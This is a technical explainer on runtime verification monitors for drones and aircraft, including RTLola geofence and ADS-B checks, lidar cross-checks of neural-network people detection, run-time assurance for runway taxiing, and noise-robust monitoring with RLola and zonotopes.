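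Of the five specifications, this one is the most closely connected to human oversight, because a remote pilot can intervene only if the remote control works. Torens and colleagues had a similar aim in checking that the autopilot switches off when the safety pilot takes over. Volocopter, however, used its check to validate a supplier's product, which gave the company evidence about the remote control before the flight.

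### Checking position broadcasts

Every drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight needs a function that detects and avoids other aircraft. This function often relies on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions by radio. A receiver on the drone can detect every nearby aircraft that carries a transmitter, but it cannot verify the broadcasts, and anyone with suitable equipment can transmit the position of an aircraft that does not exist.

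For this reason, the standard from RTCA, a US aviation standards body, requires a second sensor. This is usually active surveillance, which sends a radio signal to the other aircraft's transponder and calculates the distance from how long the reply takes. For an aircraft 3 km away, the signal's round trip takes 20 microseconds, plus the transponder's known delay. Baumeister and colleagues explain that common practice is to use the second sensor to check whether some or all of the broadcasts are false, rather than to merge the two sources.

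Their specification compares the latest values from both sensors and checks that each sensor delivers data at the expected rate. The two checks depend on each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that both sensors report once a second and another aircraft approaches at 100 m/s. The stored value can be up to a second old, so two accurate sensors can differ by up to 100 m. A threshold of 300 m leaves room for that and for measurement errors. If the second sensor slows to one report every five seconds, the difference can reach 500 m, and the monitor would report genuine broadcasts as false. The standard sets the rates, so the specification can compare the latest values directly, without the averaging that flight-phase detection needs.

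A disagreement does not always mean there is an attack. A broadcast without a matching reading from the second sensor may be false, or it may come from a real aircraft outside that sensor's range. A reading without a broadcast may come from an aircraft that has no ADS-B transmitter. A remote pilot would need to know which aircraft on the display the alert concerns and which sensor detected it, because a general warning about the broadcasts would cast doubt on all of them.

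Baumeister and colleagues note that this specification inspired the approaching-aircraft example in their RTLola tutorial. The monitor in that example treats every reported position as correct, so an attacker who simulated an aircraft that came close and kept approaching for five seconds could trigger it and send the drone into an evasive manoeuvre.

### What reached the remote pilot

In the final test flight, the monitor sent its results to the ground station that the remote pilot used. Baumeister and colleagues say that not all the monitors got as far as a flight test, and they describe a connection to the ground station for two of the five specifications:

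| Specification | What it checks | Connection to the ground station |
|---|---|---|
| Flight phase | whether the drone is always in a recognisable phase | yes |
| Geofence | whether the drone is inside its permitted area, and how soon it might leave | yes |
| Remote-control system | whether a supplier's product meets its requirements | none described |
| System checks | battery level, voltage drops, acceleration limits, and disagreement between sensors before take-off | none described |
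| Detect and avoid | whether position broadcasts match a second sensor | none described |

The geofence monitor was the more useful of the two for the pilot, because a distance and an estimated time to a breach help the pilot decide what to do and how quickly. The system checks would probably have been useful as well, since a pilot can respond to a falling battery voltage by landing early. Volocopter kept the system-check specification confidential because it reveals too much about the aircraft. The other four specifications are on GitHub, with arbitrary numbers in place of some sensitive values, so outsiders can study how they work but can't judge whether Volocopter chose sensible limits.

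A monitor in the ground station has practical advantages over the one on a circuit board in DLR's helicopter. It adds no weight to the drone, takes no computing time from the flight software and can run on an ordinary computer. But it receives only the data that the drone transmits, and receives them late. If a position takes half a second to arrive and the drone flies at 20 m/s, the drone is already 10 m beyond the position used in the monitor's calculation. If the link fails, the monitor can report that the data have stopped but can't check anything else.

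Baumeister and colleagues report how they integrated the monitors and what they learned. The flight shows that a verdict from a formal specification can get from a cargo drone to the pilot responsible for it. They do not describe the pilot's screen or the wording of the messages, and they did not measure whether the pilot noticed the messages or made better or earlier decisions. Experiments with pilots would be needed to find out how people respond to such alerts.

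### From a message to an automatic response

As a next step, Baumeister and colleagues suggest that the monitor could trigger contingency actions itself instead of notifying the pilot. This looks easy with their design, because the specification could stay as it is and verdict conversion would send the result to the flight controller rather than to the ground station.

However, a false alert only distracts the pilot and somewhat weakens their trust in the monitor, whereas a false contingency action changes the flight. Suppose that a monitor wrongly opened a parachute once in 10,000 flight hours. If the drone is to stay within one failure per billion hours, no more than one in 100,000 of these descents could end in an accident, which would be hard to achieve with a heavy drone coming down over a city. The monitor, or a counterpart to it, would also have to run on board, because a monitor on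 the ground cannot start a contingency action once the link has failed.

An automatic system would also have to choose the right action. In Schirmer's example, the aircraft responds to a problem by braking during take-off, opening a parachute in cruise flight and breaking off the approach during landing. Opening the parachute during a landing approach would be dangerous, and so would starting two of these actions at once. His extension of the Lola language lets an engineer state, for instance, that braking and the parachute must never be active together. SpecVerifier then proves that the specification guarantees this if the monitor's inputs satisfy certain assumptions. A pilot reading a display would hardly notice a delay of up to 1.5 seconds in detecting the phase of flight, but such a delay could lead an automatic system to choose the wrong action.

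The monitor can send the same verdict to the flight controller and the ground station, so an automatic action does not have to replace the message to the pilot. If the verdict went only to the flight controller, the pilot would see the drone turn or descend for no apparent reason and might try to correct it. If there is time, the message can come first, as with the geofence warning that precedes automatic braking.

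### Volocopter after the project

Volocopter entered insolvency proceedings in December 2024, the year the project published its results. In March 2025, the Chinese group Wanfeng agreed to buy Volocopter's assets for €10 million and made the company part of its Austrian subsidiary Diamond Aircraft, according to AIN's *Wanfeng’s Diamond Aircraft Absorbs eVTOL Developer Volocopter* (2025). Just over 180 of the 500 employees were to stay, according to the German broadcaster SWR, cited in Dolzall's *Insolvent Volocopter Acquired by Wanfeng Auto Holding Group* (2025).

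Since then, the company has concentrated on aircraft that carry people. It resumed work on the VoloCity, a two-seater, and in 2026 presented a lighter two-seater, the VoloXPro, priced at about €490,000. Dagens PS's *Nytt elflyg kostar som en Ferrari* reports plans for flight tests in the summer and certification at the end of 2026. The VoloDrone first flew in October 2019, and eVTOL News' *Volocopter VoloDrone (prototype)* still classes it as a prototype. Volocopter's January 2026 entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026) still lists the VoloDrone as the company's aircraft for goods, but a brief mention in a company description is weak evidence that anyone is still developing it.

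## Monitoring aircraft that rely on neural networks

An air taxi should not land while someone is standing on the landing site. A monitor can calculate from an aircraft's position whether it has crossed a geofence, but nobody has written a comparable formula for finding people in a camera image. Engineers instead use a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following explicit rules.

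Aviation's development standards fit neural networks badly. They require engineers to trace every requirement to the hardware or software that fulfils it, and back, so that the aircraft has no functions beyond those required. A network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, and engineers cannot identify which of them it uses to recognise a person in a dark coat. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* that the standards also do not account for the network's dependence on its training data. Testing every case is impossible too, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. According to Schirmer, EASA's roadmap targets 2035 for the first approved machine-learning application that does more than assist.

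A monitor avoids much of this difficulty by treating the network as a black box. It can check whether the input resembles the training data, whether the output is plausible, and whether the output agrees with other evidence. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues (2023) argue for this approach in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, a joint paper by DLR, CISPA and Iowa State University. They add that the most meaningful checks often compare the network's output with data from sensors already shown to be reliable, so the monitor needs access to data from the whole aircraft.

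### Five levels and four kinds of property

The same paper introduced the five levels, from item to operation, that Schirmer's thesis uses. The lower three come from the standards for crewed aircraft. The paper added mission and operation because an aircraft's safety also depends on where it flies and what it is used for. Its example is a camera drone that crashes once every thousand hours. Flying it over empty land may be a safe operation even though no authority would certify the drone itself as safe.

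The paper also distinguishes four kinds of property. Temporal properties concern order and timing, and statistical properties concern figures computed from measurements. Parameterized properties apply separately to each object of a given type, such as each waypoint. Spatial properties concern what is within reach of a location.

| Level | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | statistical | the average altitude over one second changes by at most 5 m from one second to the next |
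| System | statistical | lidar and camera data reach the perception software no more than 100 ms apart |
| Aircraft | temporal | a climb follows a command to climb within one second |
| Mission | parameterized | the aircraft reaches each newly added waypoint within that waypoint's time limit |
| Operation | spatial | there is always an emergency landing site within one kilometre |

Schirmer and colleagues concede that no existing language covers all four kinds. They write the statistical and parameterized examples in RTLola and the spatial ones in STREL, a logic that works on a map of connected places.

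They still prefer such languages to handwritten code, and compare the two on a version of the climb rule that requires three rising altimeter readings within a second. The RTLola specification is six lines long and the handwritten monitor is 41. The handwritten monitor also has a mistake they do not mention: it overwrites its result with every new reading, so it raises a false alarm if the aircraft climbs promptly and levels off before the second is over. That mistake supports their case, but their own formula for the emergency landing site wrongly searches within 200 m instead of one kilometre, which Schirmer's thesis corrects.

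### People at the landing site

DLR tested a system-level check of this type on a hexacopter weighing up to 15.5 kg. The drone flew a programmed route over mannequins, some partly hidden among containers, while a remote pilot stood ready to take over. A network searched about three camera images a second for people and drew a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each one it found.

The monitor compared these boxes with data from a lidar. A conventional algorithm searched the lidar's depth images about 20 times a second for blobs, compact patches that stand out from their surroundings. A person standing on flat ground should produce one. If the network reported a person where the algorithm found no blob, the monitor rejected the detection.

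Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) published the specification in *A ROS Adapter for RTLola*. Lightly edited, with new names for most of the streams, it reads:

```
input box_x, box_y, width, height: Float64, Float64, Float64, Float64
input lidar_x, lidar_y, radius: Float64, Float64, Float64

output cam_x := 1765.75 - 66.24*lidar_y
                + 1.81*lidar_y**2.0 - 0.01*lidar_y**3.0
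output cam_y := 13.91*lidar_x - 6627.13

output check(x, y, r)
    spawn with (cam_x, cam_y, radius)
    eval with box_x < x - r and x + r < box_x + width
          and box_y < y - r and y + r < box_y + height
    close @Local(200ms)

output validate := check.aggregate(over_instances: all, using: exists)
```

The first four inputs give the box's upper left corner, width and height. The next three give the centre and radius of a blob. The camera and the lidar have different resolutions and fields of view, so two output streams convert the blob's position into camera coordinates. Each blob then gets its own instance of `check`, which lasts 200 milliseconds and tests whether the blob lies inside the current box. The box passes if at least one instance returns true.

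The conversion is approximate and holds only within a certain range of altitudes. Outside that range, the monitor would look for blobs in the wrong part of the image and could reject detections of real people, so the specification should also check the altitude.

The printed version also fails to convert the blob's radius from lidar to camera pixels, although it converts the centre and one lidar pixel corresponds to about 14 camera pixels along one axis. For example, a blob at (510, 30) in the lidar image with a radius of 3 has its centre at (1138, 467) in the camera image. For a box from (1100, 420) to (1180, 520), the monitor adds and subtracts 3 camera pixels, places the blob well inside the box, and accepts it. But the radius is more than 40 camera pixels, so the blob extends beyond the left edge and the intended test would reject the box. The error makes the check more lenient, which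 may help, because a box drawn tightly around a person could easily be smaller than the blob. Baumeister and colleagues plan to replace the test with a better measure, such as how far the two areas overlap.

### One answer for each box

The network, the blob detector and the monitor ran as separate programs, or nodes, in ROS. A ROS node can publish data for any other node to read, or it can answer individual requests. The adapter supports both methods. In this test, the monitor read the published blobs. The detection software sent the monitor each box as a request and received true or false in reply. If the monitor had published its verdicts instead, the engineers would have needed extra code to match each verdict with its box.

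The reply contains the output streams' values immediately after the monitor processes the request, so a stream that the monitor evaluates only once a second may return an old result. This does not affect `validate`, which has no fixed frequency. The team generated the connecting code during ground tests and froze it before the drone flew.

The ground station displayed accepted boxes in cyan and rejected ones in pink. Baumeister and colleagues show one scene in which the monitor accepted two boxes around people, and another in which it rejected a box with no matching blob. They conclude that runtime verification improves the system's performance. The scenes show the monitor working as intended, but they don't report how many false detections the monitor removed or how many boxes around real people it rejected.

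The second number matters more for safety. The monitor checks only the boxes that the network produces, so it can't find a person the network has missed. It can, however, discard a person the network has found. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network detects 95% of people and the lidar produces a matching blob for 90% of them, independently of the network. The combined system detects

0.95 · 0.90 = 85.5%

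The share of people it misses rises from 5% to 14.5%. If the aircraft instead refused to land whenever either the network or the lidar found something, it would miss only

0.05 · 0.10 = 0.5%

but a crate on the landing site would be enough to stop it.

False alarms also reduce safety, because each aborted landing drains the battery and the aircraft may have to fly to another site. One of the hierarchy's statistical properties requires enough charge for at least two contingencies. But detections that the monitor rejects should still be visible. The pink boxes let a remote pilot look at the image and decide, if the pilot has time and the link is good enough to show it.

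### The conditions the network was trained for

Comparing outputs is of little use if the network is working in conditions it has never encountered. Torens and colleagues, who describe the same landing application, therefore also monitor its inputs. The conditions for which a learned component is designed are its operational design domain, a term that aviation adopted from the car industry. In this case they are narrower than those for the aircraft:

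| | Aircraft | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

The team chose the network's limits from the available training images and engineering judgement. At higher altitudes, a person covers fewer pixels. At higher speeds, motion can blur the image, and braking or accelerating tilts the camera. The monitor also measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy, a measure of disorder. Fixed limits exclude images that are too dark or blurred. A second test compares the values with their distribution in the training images, since an image can look clear to a person and still differ from everything the network learned from.

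According to Torens and colleagues, the flight tests indicate that this monitoring can support both performance and safety. The network can check the landing site before the descent, but its detections no longer count as reliable below 20 m. At a descent rate of 1 m/s, the aircraft takes 20 seconds to reach the ground from that height, long enough for a person walking at 1.4 m/s to cover 28 m. Another sensor or a person would have to watch the site during that time, or the team would have to train the network on images from lower altitudes.

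A monitor that reports a breach of these limits only when it happens also gives the pilot little warning. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes how to learn monitors that predict when a system is about to leave its domain.

### Staying on the centreline

Taxiing along a runway is a safer test for a neural network because the aircraft moves slowly and can stop. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), from NASA, its contractor KBR and Boeing, studied a network used for this task in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*. The network uses images from cameras on the wings to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and its angle to the centreline (the heading error). A simple controller uses both estimates to steer. The study took place entirely in the X-Plane flight simulator.

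The monitor is R2U2, which checks temporal logic formulas. One limits the aircraft's speed to less than 5 m/s while it taxis. Another requires it to cover 90% of the runway within four to five minutes. A third tolerates a heading error of more than 10° if it lasts less than two seconds:

(−10° ≤ he ≤ 10°) ∨ ¬H₍₂ₛ₎(he < −10° ∨ he > 10°)

Here, `he` is the heading error and `H` means "throughout the last two seconds". The formula is false only if the error has been outside the range for that whole time.

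A related formula has a flaw in print. It should raise an alarm if a large heading error persists for more than ten seconds:

□((|he| > 10°) U₍₀,₉₎ (|he| ≤ 8°))

The part after □ ("always") requires the error to stay above 10° until it falls to 8° or less, which must happen within nine seconds. An error of 9° meets neither condition, so the monitor would raise an alarm immediately, even though the aircraft is closer to its course than the rule requires.

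Both heading formulas also rely on the network's estimates. If the aircraft were 10 m from the centreline and the network steadily estimated 1 m, a limit on the cross-track error would not detect the deviation. He et al. note that a more realistic study would include signals such as GPS and runway maps. TaxiNet, an earlier taxiing system that Torens et al. discuss, used position and inertial sensors to detect large deviations.

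### Bounds from a statistical model

To choose R2U2's limits, He and colleagues used SYSAI, a tool that builds a statistical model from simulated runs. Each run starts with a different position and heading, and SYSAI records the largest cross-track error. It uses these results to predict the error for untried starting conditions, then selects further runs near the boundary between success and failure, where they are most informative. Engineers can use the boundary from the finished model as a limit in the monitor.

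A run counts as successful if the cross-track error stays below a threshold. With a threshold of 30 feet, almost no runs succeeded; at 40 feet about half did, and at 50 feet all did. Starting to the left of the centreline worked much better than starting to the right. Because of this difference, He and colleagues suggest checking the training data, the camera position and the controller.

The success rate also depended on the time of day. At a threshold of 40 feet, it was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than those used in training, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow appeared on the runway. An engineer who knows this can have the monitor check the time of day, but measuring the image's brightness would also detect when a cloud darkens the image at 11 a.m.

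In another experiment, a black square represented dirt or an insect on the lens. In many parts of the image it did no harm, but near the horizon and close to the front wheel it could make the system fail. The monitor therefore compares an obstruction's position with SYSAI's map of sensitive regions, calculates a risk value, and checks whether the risk persists. A simpler monitor that reacted to every spot above a certain size would cause many false alarms.

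These findings show that the bounds can reflect the network's weaknesses, including some that an engineer would not have guessed. The bounds also depend on how the network was trained, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis after retraining it. He and colleagues do not report how often the finished monitor was right. He and Schumann later extended SYSAI to help meet EASA's objectives for machine learning, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*.

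### Switching to a trusted function

He et al. based their design on run-time assurance, in which a monitor can switch control from a complex function to a trusted one. ASTM F3269-21 calls for a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The recovery functions can be much less capable than the network, but engineers must have enough evidence that they are reliable. The monitor has to cover the relevant hazards, and the recovery functions must be able to handle the situations where it intervenes.

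In the taxiing example, an intervention could go as follows. The times are illustrative and assume that R2U2 produces a result once a second.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | an insect lands on the lens, in a region where it can mislead the network |
| 1 s | the monitor detects the obstruction, and the risk value passes its threshold |
| 3 s | the risk has persisted for two seconds, and R2U2 reports a violation |
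| immediately afterwards | the switch disconnects the network's position estimate and passes the fallback's estimate to the steering controller |

The steering controller stays the same. One fallback that He and colleagues mention is dead reckoning, which calculates the current position from a known earlier one and the aircraft's movement since then. That earlier position must not come from the network's last few seconds of output, or the fallback's estimate would contain the same error that caused the switch.

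The switch also has to happen while the fallback can still keep the aircraft on the runway. If y is the distance from the centreline at which the monitor detects a problem, v the speed, θ the heading error, t the delay before the switch, s the sideways distance the fallback needs to straighten the aircraft, and w the width of the runway, then

y + v · sin θ · t + s < w / 2

With a threshold of 40 feet (12.2 m), a speed of 4 m/s, a heading error of 10° and a delay of 3 seconds, the aircraft is 14.3 m from the centreline when the fallback takes over. That leaves 8.2 m to the edge of a runway 45 m wide, but only 0.7 m if the runway is 30 m wide, in which case the wheels on one side may already be on the grass. SYSAI can determine how often the network stays within 40 feet of the centreline, but whether 40 feet is safe depends on the runway and the fallback.

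### When the reference or the fallback fails

Adding the lidar improves detection only if it and the network fail for different reasons. Fog can blind both the camera and the lidar. In the earlier calculation, an aircraft that refused to land if either the network or the lidar found something missed 0.5% of people. If fog blinded both sensors 2% of the time, that would rise to about 2.5%, and fog would account for about four in five of the missed people, so a better network would hardly help. The hexacopter's network, blob detector and monitor also ran on the same computer, so one failure could stop all three. The autopilot had its own hardware and could have kept flying, but nothing would have checked the landing site.

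A failure of the lidar alone would be less obvious. When no more blobs arrive, the last instance of `check` disappears after 200 milliseconds, and `validate` becomes false for every box. The monitor would then reject every person the network found. The reply has only two values, so the detection software cannot tell whether a blob is missing or the lidar has failed. A third value, "unknown", would solve this. To produce it, the monitor would have to count lidar images rather than blobs, because an empty landing site also produces no blobs.

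Even with both sensors working, the specification defines only a blob inside a box. A crate or a large dog may also produce one, and a person lying flat on the ground may not. Engineers can add conditions on size or movement, but a complete definition of a person in terms of pixels and distances would amount to a program that recognises people, and they used a network because they had no such program. The monitor's verdict means only that two sources agree, so a display that labelled a cyan box "person confirmed" would overstate that result.

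The recovery function also depends on assumptions. DLR's cargo project ALAADy treated ending the flight as safe because the planned routes avoided populated areas. Over a city, the same response could kill someone. An air taxi that aborts its landing needs another free site within range, and a taxiing aircraft that stops may block a runway where another aircraft is about to land.

If the recovery function is a person, the monitor has to intervene even earlier. If the radio link and the pilot's response take six seconds, as in the geofence example, the taxiing aircraft would be 18.4 m from the centreline before a command took effect, and so off the 30 m wide runway. In another option that He and colleagues list, the aircraft first stops by itself and then contacts someone on the ground. As long as the runway is clear, this gives the remote pilot time to look at the camera image and find out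 what went wrong.

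## Noisy sensors and other limits on what a monitor can conclude

A monitor that compares two sensors can raise an alarm when both are working normally. In their 2020 work on superARTIS, DLR's research helicopter, Baumeister and colleagues present a check that compares the GPS position with a position computed from the accelerometer. The monitor adds up acceleration over time to get speed, then adds up speed to get position. It raises an alarm if the two positions differ by more than 0.5 m along one axis.

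Adding up twice makes small errors grow quickly. If the accelerometer reads too high by a constant b, the computed position after t seconds is wrong by

½ · b · t²

For b = 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, the error is 0.5 m after 10 seconds, 18 m after a minute and 1.8 km after ten minutes. An error of 0.06° in the aircraft's estimated tilt has the same effect, because a small part of gravity then looks like horizontal acceleration. After about ten seconds, the monitor would therefore report that two healthy sensors disagree, and it would keep doing so for the rest of the flight.

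The printed check also assumes that the aircraft starts at rest at position zero. If the monitor starts in mid-flight at 10 m/s, the two positions move apart by 10 m every second. EASA allows 3 m for GPS errors, which is six times the alarm threshold. The check is a good example of what RTLola can express, but a remote pilot could not rely on its alarms.

### Resetting the calculation

An engineer can limit the growth by restarting the calculation every T seconds from the current GPS position and speed. With T = 5, an accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² adds up to at most 0.125 m, so it no longer causes an alarm by itself.

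But each restart also copies any GPS error into the position used to check GPS. Suppose the GPS position starts to drift sideways at 0.05 m/s. Until the next restart, the two positions differ by at most 0.25 m. After that restart, the monitor uses a GPS speed that includes the same 0.05 m/s error, so the two positions agree again. Ten minutes later, GPS is wrong by 30 m and the monitor has raised no alarm. With a perfect accelerometer and no restarts, it would have raised one after 10 seconds.

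Between restarts, the check can still detect sudden jumps of more than 0.5 m and drifts that speed up. A drift with constant acceleration exceeds 0.5 m within T seconds only if its acceleration is more than 1/T² m/s², which is 0.01 for T = 10, 0.04 for T = 5 and 1 for T = 1. Frequent restarts make the check more tolerant of a poor accelerometer, but they let larger GPS faults go undetected. They also cause new false alarms, because a GPS speed error of 0.1 m/s at a restart makes the positions differ by 0.5 m five seconds later.

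The cross-check in the paper's appendix avoids the growing error by comparing changes in speed, averaged over ten seconds. As printed, it multiplies the average acceleration by 0.01 seconds, the time between readings at 100 per second. Even an acceleration as strong as gravity then contributes only 0.1 m/s to a comparison with a threshold of 0.5 m/s, so the alarm depends almost entirely on how much the GPS speed jumps from one reading to the next. The check can detect a bad GPS signal, as in the backyard test, but it would hardly ever reveal a dead accelerometer.

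### A range instead of a single value

Instead of discarding the accumulated error, a monitor can compute how large it may have become. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, do this with RLola, or "robust Lola", an extension of the original Lola language. Their noise model follows ISO 5725, a standard for the accuracy of measurements. It splits a sensor's error into a constant offset Δ, which is unknown but the same for every reading, and a random error εₜ, which is different each time. True values τ(t) are consistent with the readings m(t) if

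there is a Δ in [−δ, δ] such that, for every t, there is an εₜ in [−μ, μ] with τ(t) + Δ + εₜ = m(t)

The engineer supplies the limits δ and μ. For an altimeter with an offset of up to 3 m and a random error of up to 0.2 m, on a drone that must stay between 50 and 60 m, the specification could look like this (the figures are invented):

```
input reading: Float
constant delta: Variable
output e: Variable
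output altitude := reading + 3.0 * delta + 0.2 * e
trigger altitude <_{0.65} 50.0 "Too low"
trigger altitude >_{0.65} 60.0 "Too high"
```

The constant `delta` stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1 that stays the same for the whole flight, while the stream `e` stands for a new unknown number in that range at every reading. Finkbeiner and colleagues call these unknowns slack variables. With them, a reading of 61.5 m becomes a range from 58.3 to 64.7 m, which is partly above the limit.

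Other monitors for noisy data return "inconclusive" in such a case. An online RLola monitor has to decide immediately, so it compares the share of the range beyond the limit with a percentage p that the engineer chooses. For a range from l to u and an upper limit c, the trigger fires if

(u − c) / (u − l) > p

The trigger fires at 61.5 m, where 73% of the range is above 60 m, but not at 60.5 m, where 58% is. These shares are not probabilities, because the noise model only limits the errors and does not specify how likely each one is.

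For a single reading, the percentage only shifts the limit. With p = 0.65, the trigger fires at readings above 60.96 m. With p = 0, it fires above 56.8 m, where the drone might be too high. With p = 1, it fires only above 63.2 m, where the drone must be too high. An engineer could set any of these limits by hand, so RLola is more useful when errors accumulate or cancel out.

Finkbeiner and colleagues test it on a simulated warehouse robot that computes its position from the distances it has travelled. Each distance has a random error of up to 0.1 and an offset of up to 0.9. After ten moves to the right and ten back, the offsets cancel, and the random errors add up to at most 20 × 0.1 = 2. With plain intervals, the offsets don't cancel, and the bound is 20 × 1.0 = 20. Because the random errors all affect the position in the same way, the monitor can count them instead of storing each one,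 which keeps its memory use constant.

The paper also prints a translation of this specification into ordinary Lola, which mistakenly omits the factors 0.1 and 0.9 and gives the offset the wrong sign when the robot has moved mostly to the left. After ten moves to the left and none to the right, the printed formulas give a range of zero width, which would mean the position was known exactly. The published tool does not use this translation.

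### Whether any true flight fits the readings

After the flight, the monitor can analyze all the readings together. RLola's offline algorithm turns the specification and the recording into equations and inequalities and passes them to Z3, a constraint solver. Z3 searches for values of the slack variables under which no trigger would have fired at any time. If no such values exist, every flight consistent with the readings violates the specification.

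Suppose the altimeter reads 49.5 m at one moment and 60.5 m a few minutes later. In both cases 58% of the range is outside the permitted altitudes, so the online monitor stays silent. The solver looks for an offset Δ and random errors ε₁ and ε₂ such that

49.5 + Δ + ε₁ ≥ 50 and 60.5 + Δ + ε₂ ≤ 60

Since the random errors are at most 0.2 m, the offset Δ must be at least 0.3 m to satisfy the first inequality and at most −0.3 m to satisfy the second. The offset is the same throughout the flight, so the drone must have been too low at the first reading or too high at the second, although the solver cannot determine which. The online monitor misses this because it evaluates each moment separately. Finkbeiner and colleagues chose this design because re-examining earlier verdicts would require storing the equations for the whole flight.

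For a rule this simple, an engineer could avoid the problem with a stream specification that stores just two numbers, the smallest and largest offsets that would still make the flight legal. The specification updates both at every reading and triggers an alarm when the smallest exceeds the largest. This works during the flight, but it becomes much harder when positions accumulate many errors.

The offline method does not confirm every online alarm either. If the only suspicious reading is 61.5 m, the online trigger fires, but the solver finds that an offset of −1.5 m would put the drone at exactly 60 m, so it treats the specification as satisfied. This suits an investigator who wants to prove a violation, because the method reports one only when no flight consistent with the readings satisfies the specification. An engineer who wants evidence that the flight was safe would need to check that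 all such flights satisfy it.

Finkbeiner and colleagues also tested a monitor that decides whether a car journey counts as a valid emissions test, using a recorded journey of about 5,500 events. When they added artificial noise, the online monitor still reached the expected verdict in most low-noise cases. The main difficulty was a rule that the car must not exceed 145 km/h for more than 3% of its time on the motorway. Many recorded speeds were close to 140 km/h, so a 4% error was enough to put them over the limit.

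The online algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the length of the recording, but the solver's appeared to grow exponentially in the robot example. On the full car journey, Z3 had no result after an hour, so the team compared running times on only 200 events. SuperARTIS's fastest sensors take 100 readings a second, so 5,500 events would be 55 seconds of flight and 200 events would be two seconds. The solver's running time also depends on the specification, but for now the method suits short, critical parts of a recording better than whole flights.

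### Zonotopes: remembering which errors are shared

If x lies between 9 and 11, plain interval arithmetic puts x − x between 9 − 11 = −2 and 11 − 9 = 2, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. If the monitor represents x as 10 + ε, with ε between −1 and 1, then x − x = (10 + ε) − (10 + ε) = 0.

The same effect matters when checking the rule that a command to climb must lead to a climb. Suppose the altimeter from the previous example reads 50 m and then 52 m. Plain intervals put the climb between −4.4 and 8.4 m, so the drone might have descended. But both readings contain the same offset, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Only the two random errors remain, so the climb is between 1.6 and 2.4 m.

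To keep track of shared errors in several quantities, the monitor can store a zonotope, a set of the form

Z = { c + g₁ε₁ + … + gₖεₖ : every εᵢ is between −1 and 1 }

The centre c contains the error-free values, and each vector gᵢ, called a generator, shows how strongly one error affects each quantity. On a graph of the first altitude against the second, the possible pairs form a narrow hexagon along the diagonal, while intervals allow every pair in the square around it.

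Zonotopes grow because every reading adds a new random error, which needs its own generator. At 100 readings a second, that is 360,000 generators an hour. The monitor can merge generators without loss if they affect all quantities in the same proportions, as on the warehouse robot's fixed tracks. This doesn't work for an aircraft that can turn in any direction, because each reading affects the x and y positions in a different ratio. The method in *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces any zonotope that gets too large with a simpler one that contains it.

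The replacement can lose precision. Suppose three errors affect x and y by (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1). Each quantity is then uncertain by ±2.5, but their difference is uncertain by only ±1. The simplest replacement is a box with two independent errors of 2.5, one for x and one for y. The ranges of x and y stay the same, but their difference is now uncertain by ±5, and every later calculation that uses the difference starts from this wider range.

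More careful methods keep the most useful generators and simplify the rest. In tests with a simulated robot that could move freely, the box caused false alarms at 6.6% of the moments without a violation, compared with 2.5% for the best method. With a limit of 50 unknowns, all methods took less than 100 microseconds per event. The new implementation processed the 5,500 events of the car journey in an average of 0.11 seconds. Its verdicts on this data were no better than those of an older tool with less exact ranges, probably because most of the uncertainty came from "if" conditions. When a condition is true for some values in a range and false for others, the monitor has to allow for both outcomes. Geofence specifications contain many "if" conditions.

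Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that if p is at most 0.5, the simplified monitor reports every violation that the exact calculation would report. They also prove that if p is at least 0.5, it reports only violations that the exact calculation would report. Both guarantees hold at p = 0.5, but the trigger then tests only whether the middle of the range is beyond the limit, and so ignores the noise. An engineer who wants to catch possible violations has to choose a lower p and accept some false alarms.

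### Choosing a method at every step

All of these tests used one reduction method throughout. In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues, 2026), the monitor selects one of four methods each time the zonotope gets too large. It extends the recent trend in a straight line to predict the next few readings, tests different sequences of methods on them, and finds the sequence that would widen the ranges least. It applies only the first method in that sequence and plans again at the next step. Because this takes a lot of computing time, the team also trained small neural networks to imitate the choices.

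They tested the approach on a simulated robot arm with five joints, which had to stay out of a forbidden region:

| How the monitor chooses the method | False alarms, as a share of events without a violation |
|---|---|
| always the best single method | 29.68% |
| the best method for the current step | 1.96% |
| planning with predicted readings | 1.78% |
| planning with the actual later readings, from a recording | 1.76% |
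| one neural network | 5.08% |
| three networks that vote, with planning when they disagree | 1.79% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from switching methods, and looking ahead adds little. The method the planner chose about 85% of the time had a false-alarm rate of 39.70% when used alone. Krsmanović and colleagues suspect it works well only if other methods occasionally give the zonotope a suitable shape.

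The neural network in this safety monitor can choose only among methods whose results all contain the original zonotope. A bad choice widens the ranges and can cause a false alarm, but it cannot make the monitor miss a violation. In about 700,000 events, the team found no missed violations.

Both results are relative to a monitor that never simplifies, not to the arm's true position. The arm sends ten readings a second, so even at 1.78%, an hour without any violation would contain about 640 false alarms, and at 29.68% it would contain about 10,700. They would probably come in bursts when the arm is near the forbidden region, but they would still soon give a remote pilot reason to doubt the monitor.

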